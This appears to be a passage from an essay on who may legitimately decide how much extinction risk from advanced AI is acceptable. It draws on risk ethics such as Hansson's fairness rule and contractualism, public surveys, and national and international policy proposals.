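1. *The risk brings a greater benefit to someone.* This sacrifices individuals too easily. Suppose a factory has a gas leak. Sending in a repairman gives him a 90% chance of dying, while releasing the gas gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1-in-1,000 chance. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 10, so weighing up the totals means sending him in.
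2. *The risk brings a greater benefit to the person exposed to it.* This would forbid most traffic, because a stranger's car journey is of no use to the people it endangers.
3. *The risk belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.* This lets drivers endanger one another. It would also allow a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society.
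4. *The system must also be fair to that person.* This is the rule Hansson proposes.

AI development would have trouble meeting the last rule. Drivers endanger one another, but only a handful of companies could expose the world to superintelligence. People in poor countries face the same risk of extinction as the companies' shareholders, and nothing guarantees them a fair share of the gains. The rule could still permit some risk if governments arranged to spread the benefits. The permitted risk would then depend on the people with the least to gain, because the system has to work to everyone's advantage.

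### What people could reasonably reject

Some philosophers replace actual consent with the rules that people *would* agree to under fair conditions. Hansson doubts that this gives an answer, because people make decisions under risk in different ways. Someone who judges each option by its worst possible outcome (maximin) may refuse a gamble that someone who maximises expected value would take. A theorist could assume that everyone decides in the same way, but then the agreement would add nothing to that assumption. The choice of attitude to risk matters a great deal in Jones's model of AI and economic growth.

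T. M. Scanlon's contractualism instead holds that an action is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject (Suikkanen 2019, *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*). People may object to a rule only on the basis of how it affects them personally, so many small complaints don't add up to a large one. It is also unreasonable to reject a rule if every alternative would burden someone else much more, so one person's objection isn't always enough to rule it out.

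Contractualists disagree about whether to weigh complaints before or after the outcome is known. Johann Frick illustrates the difference with a virus that will kill a million children unless they all receive one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 999-in-1,000 chance of complete protection and a 1-in-1,000 chance of death, so about 1,000 children will die.

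*Ex ante* contractualists consider each child's prospects before vaccination. A 1-in-1,000 risk of death is better than certain paralysis, so no child has good reason to reject the riskier vaccine. *Ex post* contractualists consider how things turn out. A child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child on crutches, so *ex post* contractualists seem to have to choose the vaccine that paralyses everyone, which Suikkanen finds counterintuitive.

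The ex ante test has problems of its own. It might let scientists pick a few people at random for painful experiments against their will, because before anyone is picked, the expected medical advances improve everyone's prospects. In another case, a hundred labourers are about to work in a field that contains one hidden mine. A villager can remove it but will catch pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury from the mine. Each labourer has a 1% chance of the injury, so each labourer's complaint is only a tenth as strong as the villager's, and under the test the mine stays. This seems wrong because somebody is certain to be hurt. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that the ex ante test cannot explain why victims of risky practices should receive compensation.

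Suikkanen proposes a compromise that weighs actual outcomes but also counts having to live under a risk as a burden.

Under contractualism, people have a strong objection to a 10% risk of extinction, which is a hundred times the risk from Frick's second vaccine. Someone dying of cancer may have a competing complaint against delay. If, for illustration, faster AI development had a 1% chance of saving her, a healthy person facing a 10% risk of extinction would have a complaint about ten times as strong as hers. If the risk of extinction were 1 in 10,000, her complaint would be about a hundred times as strong as the healthy person's. Contractualism therefore doesn't require zero tolerance of extinction risk.

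### Whether extinction is a special case

Because extinction kills everyone together, small risks of it are easy to justify to each person separately. A technology with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everybody poses the same risk to each person as one that kills about 8,000 people a year in separate accidents.

An ex post contractualist strongly objects to the separate accidents, because some people will almost certainly die in them. Curran (2025) argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that when a disaster would kill everyone or no one, contractualists should discount each complaint by how unlikely the disaster is. Each person's complaint about the extinction risk is then tiny on both tests.

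In Curran's example, a donor can either save ten patients or halve a one-in-a-million chance that an AI catastrophe kills all hundred million people in a country. Halving the risk saves 50 lives on average, but it improves each person's chance of survival by only 1 in 2 million. She concludes that anyone who refuses to add up complaints across people must choose the ten patients. British cost-benefit analysis does add up small benefits across people.

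Curran is writing about duties to help, and people usually have a stronger complaint against someone who endangers them than against someone who fails to rescue them. Her argument is still a good reason not to set a limit on extinction risk by individual complaints alone. Judged by those complaints, extinction looks easier to justify than 8,000 separate deaths, whereas on an F-N curve it is far worse. Contractualists have no obvious way to account for the loss of humanity as a whole, because it is not a burden on any one person.

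A risk of extinction is also harder to justify than everyday risks because nobody would be left to repair the harm. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes that people should not impose risks of harm beyond what they could realistically repair. But nobody can repair a single death either, so a strict version of this principle might forbid driving too.

Averages are also a poorer guide to extinction risk than to road accidents, where good and bad luck balance out over many cases. Hansson thinks nothing could balance out a nuclear war, even if people made every decision by comparing averages.

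Requiring everyone's consent would stop ordinary life, because almost everything people do puts others at some slight risk. This objection is much weaker for extinction than for driving. Very few decisions carry a realistic risk of killing everybody, so governments could require extremely broad agreement to those decisions without stopping anyone from driving. They still could not require unanimity, because among eight billion people some will always object to going ahead, and others who are dying will object to waiting. Most people would have to give or refuse their agreement through representatives.

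### Who can speak for future people

Future people cannot choose representatives. Curran cites Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill's very conservative estimate that at least 100 trillion people can be expected to live in the future. If each had a vote, they would outvote the living by 12,500 to one. No political body could give them a proportional say and still be answerable to the living.

It is unclear what complaint future people could make about extinction, because if humanity dies out they will never exist. Curran sets that puzzle aside and assumes that future people have claims on us just as the living do. She still finds their complaints weak, because people today can usually improve a distant person's prospects only slightly. In a related chapter, *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, she argues that contractualism is largely incompatible with longtermism, the view that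 the far future should have great weight in decisions today.

That reasoning is less persuasive when a developer is about to take a 10% risk of extinction. Holding back would improve the prospects of everyone who might live later by up to ten percentage points, which is not a slight change.

Living people would have to act as trustees for future people. A parliament could, for example, appoint a commissioner with the power to delay any decision that might cause extinction. The commissioner could see that future people have an interest in humanity surviving without knowing much about their tastes. But the commissioner might also have to decide whether a new AI system would increase or reduce the total danger, and the living could appoint someone who already shared their view on that question.

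### Testing the candidates

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, sorts people by whether they are exposed to a risk, benefit from it or decide on it, then looks for combinations of these roles that cause ethical problems. One obvious problem is a decision-maker who gets a large share of the benefits while other people bear most of the risk. The table shows these roles for those who might set a limit for AI, along with what they know and whom they answer to.

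| Candidate | Knowledge | Conflict of interest | Answers to | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | best on their own systems | severe, because they profit from going ahead | owners and customers | their own systems |
| Expert bodies | good, but experts disagree | varies with who employs them | whoever appoints them | advice only |
| National governments | good on threats, weaker on AI | some, because they want an advantage over rivals | their own citizens | their own territory |
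| International bodies | depends on what members share | rivalry between members | member governments | potentially worldwide |
| The public directly | weak on small probabilities | mixed, because people gain unequally | nobody else | wherever someone organises a vote |

Developers' knowledge does not make up for their conflict of interest. Miotti (2025), who works for the campaign group Control AI, objects in *Taking control* that under voluntary policies each company decides how much risk is worth taking, and may abandon its policy if it thinks a competitor is too dangerous. Bove (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* that Stuart Russell considers it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies gamble with everyone's lives. Russell also believes that the heads of the main AI companies want to stop but can't alone, because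 competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. If he is right, even company heads who want a strict limit are poorly placed to set one.

Experts can estimate the chance of a disaster, but that doesn't entitle them to decide how much risk other people should bear. Hansson adds that for a non-expert, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. The physicists who assessed the Brookhaven collider were right to eventually let others decide how much risk was acceptable.

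Koessler and colleagues consider regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds. Governments can also enforce their decisions. Scribner (2026) reports in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* that the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline in June 2026. Mythos later returned in a limited form with added safeguards.

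Governments lack some of the information they need to set a limit. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their systems can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and society's weak points. A regulator would have to make companies share what they know, and might need to produce its own risk estimates to check the companies' estimates.

An international body could represent more of the people at risk, but those people would have less control over it. Voters choose governments, governments appoint delegates, and delegates bargain with one another, so a voter who disliked the resulting limit would find it hard to remove anyone responsible.

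The public has the strongest moral claim to set the limit because it bears the risk, as Britain's Health and Safety Executive recognised. A referendum would still be a poor way to choose between limits of one in a million and one in a billion, since people have trouble telling even a 1% risk from no risk. They could more easily judge whether AI should be allowed to add as much danger as road traffic does, or what benefits would justify that.

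Setting the limit should probably be kept separate from testing against it, as in Levy and Perl's certification scheme. They treat the choice of an acceptable failure rate as a value judgment with consequences for legal liability, and leave only the testing to engineers. This makes it harder for engineers to settle the moral question unnoticed, for instance by choosing a convenient pass mark.

Some older limits came from a similar process. In Britain, the nuclear guidelines followed the Sizewell B inquiry, and the Canvey Island decision followed a discussion in Parliament. Koessler and colleagues cite the American nuclear safety goals of 1983 as an example of public consultation on a risk threshold. These procedures took place in public and left the decision to officials who had to defend it, though none required everyone's consent.

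### What the public has said

Surveys suggest that most people don't want technology companies to manage AI risk. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 400 registered American voters and 120 AI researchers, "In your opinion, who should manage risks from advanced AI?" More than half of each group chose international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations (NGOs). About 26% of voters and 15% of researchers chose technology companies. Voters were significantly warier of national governments than researchers were.

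The survey result counts against the view that a national regulator should set the limit alone. But the most popular answer combined treaties, which governments negotiate, with NGOs, which may have no official authority, so it is hard to tell what respondents wanted. The researchers who responded may not have been typical either, since only 1.5% of the 8,000 people the survey team contacted agreed to take part.

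A second question was what "we" should do about the risks. A larger share of voters than researchers wanted slower AI development, and voters rated the risks as more likely and more harmful. Both groups considered existential disasters less likely but more serious than economic or ethical harms.

Miotti cites 2023 YouGov polling from Britain and the United States in which 82% of people did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, 78% supported a "global watchdog" and 74% thought policy should prevent AI from reaching superhuman abilities. One of his sources is his own organisation, Control AI, and the phrase "global watchdog" may encourage people to agree.

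None of these answers gives a limit. Someone who wants a global watchdog might want it to allow a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000, 1 in a billion or zero. To find out, pollsters would have to ask what chance of extinction people would accept in return for a stated benefit, and check that they understood the numbers. Such a poll would also test Häggström's guess that most people would reject even a 1% risk.

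### Who claims the authority now

Companies, governments and campaigners have all proposed ways to control AI risk, but they rarely say how likely a catastrophe may be.

| Claim | Who decides | Level of risk allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | each company | each company sets its own thresholds |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, in force since November 2025 | participating governments | no number |
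| FRONTIER Act, revised version | an American regulator | no binding federal safety standards |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | the US Congress | no superintelligence at all |
| Miotti's international consortium | participating governments and their experts | extinction risk below an "acceptable threshold" |

At the Seoul summit, governments said they intended to identify thresholds at which AI risks would be severe without suitable safeguards. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies could define their own thresholds by a model's abilities, its estimated risk, its safeguards or the way people use it. A company could therefore keep its promise to set thresholds without stating a probability.

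Levy and Perl describe the Council of Europe convention as the first binding international treaty on AI. They find that none of the major frameworks, including those of the EU, China and the United States, defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. China's rules classify risk largely by whether a system can shape political debate, rather than by how many people it might kill.

Scribner reported in September 2026 that the United States has no mandatory national framework for AI companies. Under a voluntary scheme, officials can get up to 30 days of early access to new models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the floor of the House of Representatives by mid-September.

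The FRONTIER Act shows how a law can regulate AI without setting a limit. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the version that members of Congress introduced in July. That version would require developers of the most advanced models to assess catastrophic risks, report incidents and undergo independent audits, with stricter duties for larger companies. By December, according to the publication Transformer, a revised version would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The revised version would not set a binding standard for how dangerous a model has to be before officials can block it.

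Transformer also described two rival proposals that would give the government a more direct role. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

A ban on superintelligence is the simplest of these proposals because officials would not have to estimate how dangerous each superintelligent system is. They would still have to decide which systems count as superintelligent and how much risk to allow from less capable ones.

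Miotti would give the most power to an international body. His consortium would be the only organisation allowed to train models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the amount at which the EU begins to presume systemic risk. It would also maintain a "kill switch" for stopping dangerous training or withdrawing a model, and test it in regular drills. Companies training models below the cap but above a lower threshold would have to show that their systems were safe. The cap is easy to check, but he set it at about the size of ChatGPT, so it would stop companies from training anything like today's leading models. The consortium would still need to decide how much risk to accept in its own research.

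### National power over a worldwide risk

In 1983, American nuclear regulators set a goal for societal risk that covered a population they could count, the people living within 50 miles of a plant. Nearly all of them lived under the government that set the goal. Koessler and colleagues think a limit for AI may have to cover harm anywhere in the world, because companies offer their services globally.

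The United States has about 4% of the world's population. If Congress allowed a 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of extinction, the expected deaths would be 800,000 per year, about 770,000 of them in other countries. Most of the people at risk could not vote out the politicians who made that decision.

Other governments might well have chosen a different limit. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of official limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people. For the transport of dangerous substances, British authorities considered a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 unacceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels, Swiss authorities set the limit at 1 in a billion, 100,000 times stricter. The different activities may explain some of the gap, but each country can also keep its own rule for its own territory. Countries can't have separate limits on human extinction, so without an agreement, whichever one allows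 the most dangerous system sets the limit for all the others.

A government needs less authority to forbid a risk of human extinction than to permit it. Britain could ban the carcinogen 2-naphthylamine without asking other countries because the ban put nobody abroad in danger. Banning dangerous AI may deprive foreigners of some benefits, but permitting it puts their lives at risk. Similarly, a company can adopt a stricter limit than the law requires without asking anyone, but it has no comparable right to choose a looser one for the whole world.

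The danger of falling behind doesn't give any country the right to accept the risk on behalf of the others, but it is a good reason to negotiate a joint slowdown. It is also the usual objection to a country acting alone. Scribner reports the worry that slowing American companies would give China an advantage, and calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would benefit if everyone slowed down but each loses by slowing down alone. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic supported a call for governments to create a coordinated framework for slowing risky jumps in capability.

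A treaty between the United States and China could control much of the danger, but the two countries have only about 22% of the world's people. They could give the rest some say by publishing the proposed limit and the evidence for it, and letting other governments challenge both before any company went ahead. Hansson's fairness rule would also require them to share the benefits with the countries that bear the risk.
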